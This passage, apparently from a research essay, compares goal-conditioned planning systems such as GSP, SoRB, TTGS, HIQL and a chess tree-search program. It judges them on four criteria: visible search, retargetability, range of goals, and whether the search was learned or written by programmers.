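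Each step of a GSP plan is an action with known effects, so the plan can't contain a false shortcut. But someone has to write down the rules, whereas SoRB and TTGS learn without them. GSP is also general only within each domain, so a network trained on Blocksworld doesn't transfer to Sokoban. GSP failed completely on a sliding puzzle with 24 tiles, where the search never found a solution to learn from.

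### Four separate criteria

Much of the disagreement comes from treating search as a single property instead of asking separately how a system is structured, how retargetable it is, how broad its goals are, and where its search comes from.

| System | Visible comparison of candidates | New goal without retraining | Range of goals | Who or what produced the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy network alone | No | Yes | States like those in the data | No visible search |
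| HIQL | No | Yes | States like those in the data | No visible search |
| SoRB or TTGS | Yes | Yes | States like those in the data, and some conditions on the route | Programmers |
| GSP with search | Yes | Yes | Combinations of relations among any number of objects, within one domain | Programmers |
| Chess program with tree search | Yes | No | Winning at chess | Programmers |

The chess program shows that a system can search extensively without being easy to retarget. NicholasKees and janus note that the tree search would work with a different evaluation function. But the program's networks have only learned to predict wins, so a new objective would require new training.

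The goal-conditioned policy alone is retargetable but has no visible search. Adding a planner supplies visible search and slightly widens the range of goals, but it can't provide evidence of learned search, which would have to come from inside a trained network.
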